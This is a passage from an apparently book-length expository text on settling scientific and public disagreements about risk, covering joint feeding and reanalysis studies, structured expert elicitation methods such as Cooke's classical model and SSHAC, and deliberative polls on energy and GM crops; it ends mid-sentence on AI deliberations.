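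The published results changed some people's views. Testbiotech accepted that G-TwYST had found no clear signs of harm, and said the authorities should take this into account in judging NK603. It was also glad that Séralini's paper had led to a second detailed feeding study of the same maize. But farmers often spray more heavily than the researchers had, and many newer crops combine several modified traits, so Testbiotech did not think the result showed much about genetically modified food in general. It recommended fewer approvals while the uncertainties remained. In its reply to Menuel, the French agriculture ministry said all three projects confirmed the earlier safety assessments. AFBV, a French association that promotes plant biotechnology, said they refuted Séralini.

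Séralini called the trial unreliable in a paper that GMWatch publicised in *Call for retraction of EU-funded G-TwYST study on GM maize* (2020). Inf'OGM reported Criigen's argument that the protocols were too different to compare, because G-TwYST had followed general toxicity for only one year. Critics also noted that the control diets contained glyphosate. Steinberg and colleagues had measured low levels in every diet, probably from ingredients other than the maize, and judged them harmless. Agreeing before the trial on how much contamination was acceptable would at least have prevented that argument.

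On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted new rules for plants that breeders make by precisely changing a plant's own genes or by adding genes from a plant it could breed with. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that plants with changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding will need only a check that they qualify, after which regulators will treat them like conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes will still need a full risk assessment, authorisation and labels. The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, according to Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, but most of it will not apply until 2028.

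NK603 and MON810 contain genes from other species, so the older, stricter law still covers them. Legislators also kept newer plants out of the lighter category if they tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). The two kinds of maize in the feeding trials have these traits, and the trials found no harm from either, so health data alone cannot explain the exclusion. Opposition to modified crops also has other grounds, as Britain's public debate showed in 2003.

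### The Harvard air pollution data

The dispute over fine particles, which come from burning fuel and penetrate deep into the lungs, began with a 1993 study by a Harvard team. The researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and the refusal made its critics more suspicious.

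Harvard then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. EPA and the motor industry fund the institute jointly, so neither side could easily dismiss it as working for the other. The institute appointed an expert panel to oversee the work, and the statistician Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the reanalysis team. Harvard let the team see the confidential records. The team checked a sample against the original questionnaires and death certificates, recalculated the results, and then tested other statistical models and other possible explanations for the deaths.

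In its 2000 report, the team estimated the difference between the cities at 28 per cent, almost the same as Harvard's figure. It found some errors in the data, but none that changed the conclusion. The team also reported new results that neither side had been arguing about. The link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths in the Cancer Society data, so particles might not be responsible for the whole effect.

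The political argument continued. Industry had also sued over the limits, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not consider costs when setting them. In January 2021 EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not public, but a court threw it out within weeks. Opponents could still object to the cost of cleaner air or to confidential data in general, but after the reanalysis they had little reason to say that the Harvard researchers had miscalculated.

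### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and can linings, weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. University scientists had repeatedly reported that very low doses harmed animals, while regulators relied on standard toxicity tests that mostly showed no such harm. In 2012 US government agencies began a programme called CLARITY-BPA to combine the two kinds of research. An FDA laboratory would run a standard two-year rat study, with doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Fourteen university laboratories would examine animals or tissue from the same study for effects that standard tests do not look for.

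To guard against bias, the organisers had university researchers work on coded samples and deposit their raw data in a government database before they learned which animals had received BPA. Neither side could later accuse the other of picking animals that suited its case or adjusting the measurements once the treatment groups were known.

FDA and university scientists studied BPA in a joint programme but disagreed about what it showed. In 2018 FDA said that its part of the programme had found minimal effects and supported the existing uses of BPA. Several of the university scientists concluded from the same programme that BPA was harmful even at the lowest dose. Some effects, including an increase in mammary tumours, had appeared at a low dose but not at higher ones. Government toxicologists expected real harm to increase with dose, so they suspected that these effects were due to chance.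 The university scientists replied that hormones can have effects at low doses that disappear at higher ones. They also thought that the strain of rat was insensitive to oestrogen and that BPA might have contaminated the control animals. The programme had set rules for sharing and coding the samples, but the two sides had not agreed on which pattern of results would count as harm.

European agencies later split over a similar question. In April 2023 EFSA set a tolerable daily intake for BPA of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times lower than its temporary limit from 2015. It relied on mouse studies in which BPA raised the number of one type of immune cell. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency doubted that this change was harmful in itself, and the German institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The agencies described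 their disagreement in the joint documents that EU law requires in such cases, but did not resolve it. In December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

### Why the air pollution study did better

Krewski's team had the easiest question, which was whether Harvard had handled its data properly and whether the result depended on the choice of model. Both sides could recognise a problem, such as missing death certificates or an association that vanished under a reasonable alternative model. The CLARITY scientists had to decide whether BPA was harmful, but they disagreed about what counts as harm. The feeding trials were of intermediate difficulty, because international guidelines set out how to run a rat study but Séralini's side had never agreed that those guidelines were adequate.

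Control of the data mattered less than expected. Independent access helped the Harvard study a great deal because critics suspected that the university was hiding something. CLARITY's rules on coded samples and deposited data were at least as strict, but they could not resolve a disagreement between people who accepted the same tumour counts and differed on how to interpret them. G-TwYST offered early access only to people who signed an agreement, which probably reassured fewer critics than an arbiter they had helped to choose.

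Disagreements about values limited what any of the studies could resolve. The argument over air pollution limits was partly about money, but the reanalysis did not have to settle that. In the maize dispute, campaigners also objected to Monsanto's influence and to the way officials had framed the research, and no result in rats could resolve those objections. G-TwYST's own researchers interviewed people involved in the disputes over this maize, aspartame and BPA. They concluded that conflicting values are central to such controversies, and that regulators make them worse by presenting their assessments as value-free.

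Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and none of them followed the full protocol. CLARITY came closest, but the two sides did not agree beforehand on which results would change their minds. Its failure is better evidence for including that step than against joint studies.

Designing a study together would be useful for the preservative even if the experiment were never run. Suppose the toxicologists plan to test a tenth of the original dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the tumour rate should rise from 6 per cent to 7.2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, they would need about 6,700 rats in each group. With the usual 50, they would probably detect no increase whether or not there was a threshold, and believers in a threshold would wrongly claim the result as support. At half the original dose, about 350 rats per group would be enough, but a clear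 result would leave the effects of lower doses uncertain. The two sides could work this out in an afternoon and might well decide that the first experiment was not worth running. The agency would still have to decide by 30 June, using the experts' best estimates of the effects at untested doses.

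## Turning expert disagreement into numbers

The food agency has no time for another feeding study, but it could use structured expert judgement, which asks the toxicologists for numerical estimates and how unsure they are of them. Although this adds no data about the preservative, it gives officials a measure of the experts' uncertainty, which a committee vote does not. A small panel could plausibly finish before 30 June.

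### Asking for a range

The agency first needs a quantity that somebody could measure in principle. It might ask how many extra liver cancers would occur among a million people who ate the bread every day for life, rather than whether the preservative is dangerous. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, call the toxicity of a new substance in humans an ideal subject for the method, because it is measurable in theory but not in practice. They see no use for the method when anyone can observe the answer, as with the speed of light, or when nobody has relevant expertise, as with the behaviour of a god.

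The agency then chooses its experts, often by asking scientists in the field to nominate colleagues. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, panels had between 4 and 21 members. An interviewer trains the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and warns them about common errors, such as overconfidence and staying too close to the first number they hear.

Each expert usually gives three numbers. A toxicologist who answers 1, 10 and 100 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true number of extra cancers is below 1, an even chance that it is below 10, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 100. Statisticians call the three numbers the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

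This format causes trouble when the answer might be zero. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert who gives zero as the 5th percentile is claiming a 5 per cent chance of a negative number. Toxicologists who believe in a threshold would have this problem, since they think the preservative probably causes no cancers. The agency should therefore ask separately how likely it is that a threshold protects people and how many cancers to expect if it does not.

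### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The main methods differ in what happens after experts give their first estimates. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and the organiser circulates their answers and reasons without names. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, but experts may still move towards the middle without having learned anything. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises both Delphi and committees for "forcing agreement" to eliminate uncertainty. That is too harsh on Delphi organisers who report the remaining spread, though it is often hard to tell whether the spread narrowed because experts were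 better informed or because they were being polite.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Australian researchers developed, allows open discussion but does not require agreement. Experts first work alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then see everyone's answers and discuss why they differ. For example, one toxicologist may have assumed that people eat two slices of bread a day and another six. Finally, each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

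Averaging treats every expert as equally good at estimating. In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, and two colleagues proposed testing this assumption. In Cooke's "classical model", experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who do well on them.

Judging experts by reputation would take less work, but reputation seems to be a poor guide to performance. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their experience and publication records but not their performance.

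### How Cooke's model sets the weights

Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Experts do no better than anyone else on general questions, such as what the population of Venice is, and their answers do not predict how well they will judge their own subject. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that a forthcoming report will answer. For the preservative, if feeding studies of other additives are due for publication in May, an analyst might ask what liver tumour rates they will report.

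The analyst gives each expert two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's probabilities match reality. The expert's three percentiles for each question divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. For *n* seed questions, the mismatch is 2*n* times the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals, where *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the approximate probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right, which the analyst gets from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher score is better.

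The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert who puts the share of a population exposed to a hazard between 5 and 10 per cent is more helpful than one who puts it between 3 and 90 per cent, if both are well calibrated. For each question, the analyst adds up *p* ln(*p*/*r*) across the intervals, where *r* is the fraction of the whole plausible range that lies in each interval, then averages the totals over the questions.

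An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but is zero if calibration is below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so precise estimates cannot make up for poor calibration.

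Suppose three toxicologists, Ana, Ben and Carl, answer ten seed questions and then estimate the extra cancers per million people. The cutoff is 0.05.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Information | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × information | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Weight | 59% | 41% | 0% |
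| Extra cancers per million (5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) | 1, 10, 100 | 10, 100, 200 | 100, 125, 150 |
| Chance of more than 100 per million | 5% | 50% | 95% |

EPA's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 equals 100 cancers per million. With equal weights, the chance that the preservative's risk exceeds the benchmark is 50 per cent, the average of the experts' 5, 50 and 95 per cent. Cooke's method gives Ana's 5 per cent a weight of 0.59 and Ben's 50 per cent a weight of 0.41, which lowers the chance to about 23 per cent. It also lowers the middle estimate from 100 cancers per million to about 47, if each expert's probability is spread evenly between the percentiles.

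Carl lost his vote because half of the true values fell outside his ranges. His central estimate of 125 is what the rat study implies if risk is proportional to dose. The seed questions showed that he is overconfident about tumour rates, but he could still be right that there is no threshold.

A single result can also change the weights sharply. If one more true value had fallen below Ben's range instead of in the interval next to it, his calibration score would have dropped from 0.31 to 0.047. He too would have received no weight, and the combined estimate of the chance of exceeding the benchmark would have been Ana's 5 per cent.

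### Does weighting help?

Of the 322 experts in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. In one study, nine experts estimated the cost to the Great Lakes region of species carried by ships. The best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was about one in a billion. Only two experts received any weight in the combined estimates. Weighting all nine equally hardly changed the central estimates, but it made the 90 per cent ranges a third wider on average.

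Weighting can also change the answer. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the chance that various elderly patients would die within 30 days. Two surgeons in training received 93 per cent of the weight, which a hospital might find hard to justify to its senior surgeons, whose estimates counted for little. With these weights, the combined estimates ranged from 12 to 51 per cent across the patients, compared with 21 to 63 per cent with equal weights.

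In early tests, Cooke's method beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the testers used Cooke's own score and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some seed questions and checks the result on others. The first researcher to try this left out one question at a time, and Cooke's method won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two other researchers found a clear advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40. Cooke replied that leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly and so biases the test against his method.

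Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the experts' weights using 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. But the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones. They scored higher because success was still measured as calibration multiplied by information, and their ranges were much narrower. An official who mainly fears an unexpectedly extreme result might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

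In an analysis of 62 studies, the weighted central estimate was closer to the truth than the equal-weight one in 74 per cent of comparisons, which gives Cooke some independent support on a different measure.

Critics also doubt that a handful of questions can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most of the 33 studies used ten questions. The standard score also assumes that the seed questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction for when they are not.

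Weighting probably helps most when a panel includes some poor estimators. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts and found that simple averaging did well when all of them were strong but became fragile when some were unreliable. An agency rarely knows in advance which kind of panel it has, but it can calculate and publish both the weighted result and the simple average. A large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual answers.

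### Two earthquake studies of the same plants

American nuclear regulators learned in the 1980s how much the procedure can affect the numbers. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that nobody can estimate their frequency from records alone. Two organisations therefore asked experts how often strong shaking would occur at nuclear plants there.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, sent its experts written questionnaires. They could ask for any data they wanted, but they did not meet and had little encouragement to discuss their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the electricity industry, put its experts into teams of a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist. It gave every team the same database and held workshops where the teams compared hypotheses.

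The two studies covered 56 of the same sites and produced significantly different results. Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher for the rare, severe shaking that matters most to reactor safety, which has a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. According to the NRC, one cause was how Livermore's experts treated two numbers that together describe how often earthquakes of each size occur. Another was that one ground-motion expert's estimates were far outside the range of the other four and pulled up the average. Differences remained after Livermore revised its method.

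In 1993 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) began to examine the problem for the NRC, the Energy Department and the industry institute. Some sponsors wanted it to decide which study was correct. The committee chose instead to design a better procedure, because it had concluded that such differences commonly come more from how people run a study than from the science.

### The SSHAC process

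The committee separated three jobs that earlier studies had muddled. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator considers all the models impartially, including any of their own. An integrator combines them into a probability distribution and takes responsibility for defending it. One person can do more than one job, but everyone has to know which one that person is doing at the time. In a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled with the roles.

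The committee wanted experts to agree on a fair description of what the whole scientific community thinks, according to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. This is easier than getting them all to accept the same answer or the same probabilities, which may be impossible while the science is unsettled. For example, a toxicologist who doesn't believe in a threshold dose could still accept that 60 per cent of informed colleagues do.

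This also gave the committee a way to handle outliers. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, the integrator can give it a hundredth instead.

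The committee defined four levels of study, and all four now require independent review:

- **Level 1:** A small team reviews the existing data and models and builds a distribution from them.
- **Level 2:** The team also consults outside specialists, including proponents of rival models.
- **Level 3:** The team holds at least three workshops, on the data, on the competing models and on its own preliminary results. Proponents argue in front of the team, and a review panel follows the work throughout.
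- **Level 4:** Several experts or teams each make their own assessment, and a facilitator helps them to challenge one another and then integrates the results.

The largest jump in cost is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 4-style study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years, although later panels of four or five experts answered narrower questions in about one. The food agency could complete a Level 2 study by 30 June. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC told American plant operators to reassess their earthquake hazards, and the operators used Level 3. The operator of Diablo Canyon, where the inspector Michael Peck had questioned the earthquake risk, completed its study of nearby faults in 2015.

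The committee originally aimed to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold. Because some people took this to mean a poll of scientists, the NRC changed the wording to "technically defensible interpretations", which gives the integrators more power. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* instructs them to leave out any model they consider indefensible, instead of giving it a token weight.

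The guidelines require written reasons for excluding a model, and reviewers must confirm that the team considered the full range. According to the guidelines, however, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured that range. Cooke's method would provide some check by scoring the experts on questions with known answers. SSHAC relies instead on argument and review. This suits disputes over rival models better but makes it harder to notice if the whole team is overconfident.

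### EPA's twelve experts

EPA used another approach for fine particles. By 2006 the Six Cities reanalysis had largely settled whether the Harvard researchers had calculated correctly, but not how many deaths cleaner air would prevent. That number mattered because avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the monetary benefits in EPA's main analyses of air pollution rules. Published studies reported statistical margins of error, which leave out doubts about whether particles cause the deaths at all. In 2002 a National Research Council committee had advised EPA to quantify such doubts, if necessary by asking experts.

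EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes how the agency's contractor chose twelve experts through peer nomination. Eight were epidemiologists, three were toxicologists and one came from medicine. The experts met in January 2006 to discuss the evidence and the draft questions. Interviewers then questioned each expert for about eight hours. They first asked about biological mechanisms, possible errors in the studies and the chance that the link between particles and deaths was causal. They then asked how much adult deaths in the United States would fall if average particle levels fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Each expert answered with five percentiles and could watch a graph of the answer change while adjusting it.

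In June the experts met again and saw everyone's answers with the names removed. The organisers did not push for agreement. Experts could change their answers privately if they explained why. Four made adjustments, but only one changed his percentiles.

The published report lists the participants by name and labels each one's answers with a letter from A to L. Their central estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. In a city where 10,000 adults die each year, that would mean 70 to 160 fewer deaths. Ten experts thought it at least 90 per cent likely that particles cause early deaths. Expert G said 70 per cent and Expert K said 35 per cent. K was also the only one to include a threshold, and thought it 50 per cent likely that one existed.

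Most of the experts disagreed about the size of the effect, while two seriously doubted that it existed. Averaging their answers would have hidden this difference. Suppose an expert thinks that cleaner air would prevent 100 deaths a year in a city if the link is causal, but gives only a 35 per cent chance that it is. The expert's average estimate is 35 deaths prevented, even though the expert thinks the true number is probably zero.

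EPA also tested how much each expert affected the pooled estimates. In a simplified analysis, no expert shifted an estimate by more than 8 per cent, which made chance outliers less of a worry than at Livermore. The agency included the elicitation in its *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010), so K's minority view was still on record four years later.

The agreement among the other experts is weaker evidence than it looks. They all relied on the same few long-term studies, which some had written themselves, so a mistake in the data would have affected most of the panel. The charts identify experts only by letter, which lets them speak freely but makes them less accountable, because nobody outside the project can ask K to defend the 35 per cent.

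### When an average hides the disagreement

Suppose half of the toxicologists are sure that the preservative is harmless below a threshold dose and that people who eat the bread stay below it, while the other half are sure that risk is proportional to dose. The first half would expect no extra cancers and the second half 125 per million. The average is 62.5 per million, or 1 in 16,000, which is within EPA's benchmark. But nobody on the panel believes that figure, and half of them think the preservative exceeds the benchmark. The average is enough for an official who wants only the expected number of cancers, but anyone deciding whether the preservative meets the benchmark, or whether to pay for research on thresholds, needs to know about the split.

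Averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities gives worse results. For Ana, Ben and Carl, it would produce a 90 per cent range of 37 to 150 cancers per million. Ana sees an even chance that the true number is below 10, so the result would barely reflect her view, even though it supposedly gives her a third of the weight. Colson and Cooke report that this shortcut produced poorly calibrated estimates in 18 of their 33 studies, and that unwary analysts still use it.

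Pooling is also misleading if the experts are answering different questions. The scientists who studied bisphenol A disagreed about which biological changes count as harm. An average of their probabilities of "harm" would have been meaningless because they defined the word differently. The agency has to settle the definition first, or ask about something narrower, such as tumour rates.

Officials can check whether an average is safe to use by making the decision with each expert's answer in turn. If they would approve the preservative whether they used Ana's, Ben's or Carl's numbers, the disagreement does not affect the decision and a single figure is enough. If they would approve it on Ana's numbers but refuse it on Carl's, they should publish both answers with the reasons and say which one they relied on.

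## Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

Even with perfect estimates, the food agency would still have to judge whether bread that keeps a week longer is worth an added cancer risk of 1 in 8,000. The agency could run an ordinary opinion survey, but most people have never thought about preservatives. The American political scientist James Fishkin argues in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that people have little reason to study a question on which they have one vote among millions. Some will give an opinion anyway, as many Americans did when pollsters asked about the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975".

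In 1988 Fishkin came up with the deliberative poll, which is meant to find out what people would think if they had the time and the means to study the question.

### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite some or all of those people to a meeting, usually over a weekend. Before the meeting, participants receive a briefing on the case for and against each option. An advisory group with members from opposing sides checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.

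At the meeting, participants talk in groups of about 12 to 15. Trained moderators keep the discussion civil and supply no facts. Each group agrees on questions for experts with opposing views, who answer them in front of everyone. Fishkin doesn't want the experts to give speeches. At the end, each participant fills in the original questionnaire again.

*Energy Choices DP One Page* (2010) explains that nobody asks the participants to reach a consensus. The result is a pair of percentages for each question. For the preservative, 20 per cent of participants might favour approving it before the weekend and 35 per cent after.

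Fishkin recommends that organisers compare participants' first answers with those of everyone else in the original survey, because people who give up a weekend to discuss food additives may be unusual. He also recommends questioning a control group that stayed at home, since the news may change opinions too.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises research in which participants learned a measurable amount and average opinions often changed substantially. On complex policies, opposing camps sometimes moved closer together. Fishkin, who owns the Deliberative Polling trademark, did much of this research with his colleagues. Rowe et al. (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, are less impressed by public engagement exercises in general. They say organisers rarely evaluate these exercises, and usually do so badly when they try.

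### Citizens' juries and consensus conferences

A citizens' jury is much smaller than a deliberative poll and produces a joint recommendation. The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the method in the 1970s. Between one and two dozen people hear witnesses for several days, discuss the evidence and write down what they think the authorities should do.

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, began running a similar procedure called a consensus conference in 1987. About 15 lay people spent two weekends learning about a technology and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts in public and wrote a joint statement for politicians and the press. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament kept projects on animals out of a new biotechnology research programme.

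Jurors write their own text, so they can give reasons, attach conditions and complain that the question was badly chosen. But a jury is too small to measure public opinion. If the public were evenly divided over the preservative, about three in ten randomly chosen juries of 15 would start with at least ten members on the same side. A two-thirds majority would almost never arise by chance in a random sample of 300. The pressure to agree on a text can also hide a minority that a poll would have counted.

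Journalists often confuse the two methods. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* (2017) called a deliberative poll of 471 people a "Citizens' Jury".

### Texas, 1996 to 1998

Texas electricity companies had to consult the public before asking the state's Public Utility Commission for permission to build or buy new sources of power. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission insisted on scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to become informed. Eight companies responded by holding deliberative polls, each with about 175 to 250 customers.

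*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports the results of the polls, which Lehr had helped to organise. Before deliberating, more than half of the customers generally wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first, while 5 to 25 per cent preferred to start with energy efficiency. Support for efficiency rose in every poll, but support for renewables as the first choice often fell, apparently because customers realised that renewables could not meet all of the demand.

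Customers nevertheless became more willing to pay for renewables. The median amount they would add to a monthly bill was between $1 and $5 before the meetings, depending on the company, and between $1.50 and $6.50 afterwards. For efficiency, the median rose from zero to between $1 and $3 everywhere except El Paso. In Houston, the share who wanted the company to use more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 per cent, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Houston Light Power Customers Voice Strong Opinions*.

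The results surprised the company executives and state regulators who attended the meetings, and the companies began to include renewable energy in their plans. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) credits the polls with persuading Pat Wood, who chaired the commission, to take wind power seriously. In 1999 the legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003 Texas had more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity. Lehr and colleagues don't attribute all of this to the polls, since Texas also had good sites and the new projects could compete with fossil fuels on price.

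Sceptics doubted that customers would pay what they had promised. More than a year after its poll, one company asked the participants about adding 25 to 50 cents a month to every bill to pay for a wind farm, and they found this acceptable. This was still only a survey answer, but it concerned an actual project and its price.

### Japan, 2012

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan's government reconsidered its energy policy. In the summer of 2012 it asked the public to choose among three levels of nuclear power for 2030: none, 15 per cent of electricity, or 20 to 25 per cent. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) describes how the government combined public hearings, written comments and a deliberative poll.

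The poll's organisers telephoned 6,849 voters, and 285 of them attended a weekend meeting in August. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that support for the zero option among participants rose from 32.6 per cent in the first survey to 41.1 per cent in the second and 46.7 per cent in the third. The second survey took place when participants arrived, so more than half of the increase came before they had discussed anything. The briefing materials, the huge anti-nuclear demonstrations then taking place in Tokyo, or both may have caused this early increase. According to *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*, support for the 15 per cent option fell from 16.8 to 15.4 per cent, and support for the highest option stayed at 13 per cent.

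In September a council of ministers adopted a strategy to make zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s. White thinks the poll strongly influenced how officials interpreted the whole debate, although he gives the demonstrations much of the credit for the target. After industry, local governments and foreign governments objected, the Cabinet resolved only to take the strategy "into account" while keeping its policies flexible. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) says the Cabinet followed the strategy's recommendation, but White's reading fits the Cabinet's wording better.

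The governing party lost an election in December. The new government dropped the target, and its 2014 energy plan called nuclear power an important source of electricity. Exit polls suggested that most voters still wanted to phase it out but had voted on other issues.

### South Korea, 2017

President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, but when he took office they were 28.8 per cent complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. He suspended the work and said the government would follow the result of a public deliberation.

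According to Participedia, a wiki about public participation, a committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. It chose 500 of them by lot, matching the mix of sexes, ages and opinions about the reactors in the original survey. Over the next month, participants received a 70-page book in which supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter. Half the copies printed the opponents' chapter first. Participants could also watch online lectures and send questions to experts. The process ended with a three-day meeting, and 471 people completed it.

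In the final survey, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to abandon them. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that about 130 participants were undecided when the three-day meeting began and about 13 when it ended. Many of those who had been undecided came to favour finishing the reactors. The head of the committee said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

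Of the same participants, 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power in the long run, 35.5 per cent wanted no change and 9.7 per cent wanted more. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that they chose to finish the reactors because the country could not switch to other sources immediately.

Moon accepted both answers. He restarted construction and said he would allow no further reactors. Jang (2017), in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*, thought the poll would help manage the conflict and give Moon's gradual phase-out some legitimacy. But the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after taking office in 2022.

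In *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, Matsui (2020) compares the two countries and finds that Japan's participants were much less representative, interested groups had no part in running its poll, and its government was less committed to the result.

### GM Nation? and the people who turn up

Britain took a different approach in 2003, when the government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. McCarthy (2003), in *GM crops?*, counted 675 meetings in six weeks, and The Open University puts the number of forms at about 37,000. The official report described deep hostility to the crops and widespread mistrust of both government and multinational companies.

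Independent researchers who observed the debate concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of public opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). People who dislike modified crops have a reason to attend an open meeting, while those who don't mind them mostly stay at home. The organisers had partly anticipated this, and also ran ten small discussion groups that each met twice and excluded anyone already involved in the controversy. These groups offered some check on the open meetings but were too few to measure national opinion.

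Japan's debate over nuclear power shows how large the distortion can be, because it included both a random sample and an open invitation to comment. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* reports that in an early batch of about 7,000 written comments, 81 per cent wanted to scrap nuclear power outright. In the deliberative poll, only 47 per cent chose the milder option of zero nuclear power by 2030. A senior official had noted that the government could dismiss the public hearings as biased against nuclear power, but it could not so easily dismiss the poll on those grounds.

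In March 2004 the British government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of genetically modified maize, but the company behind it soon gave up the plan. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told The Open University that "the Government didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

### Deliberations about AI

Technology companies have organised most of the best-known deliberations about AI. Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University on a forum about AI chatbots. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the laboratory, says that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring finding of such forums is that people accept many uses of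 chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

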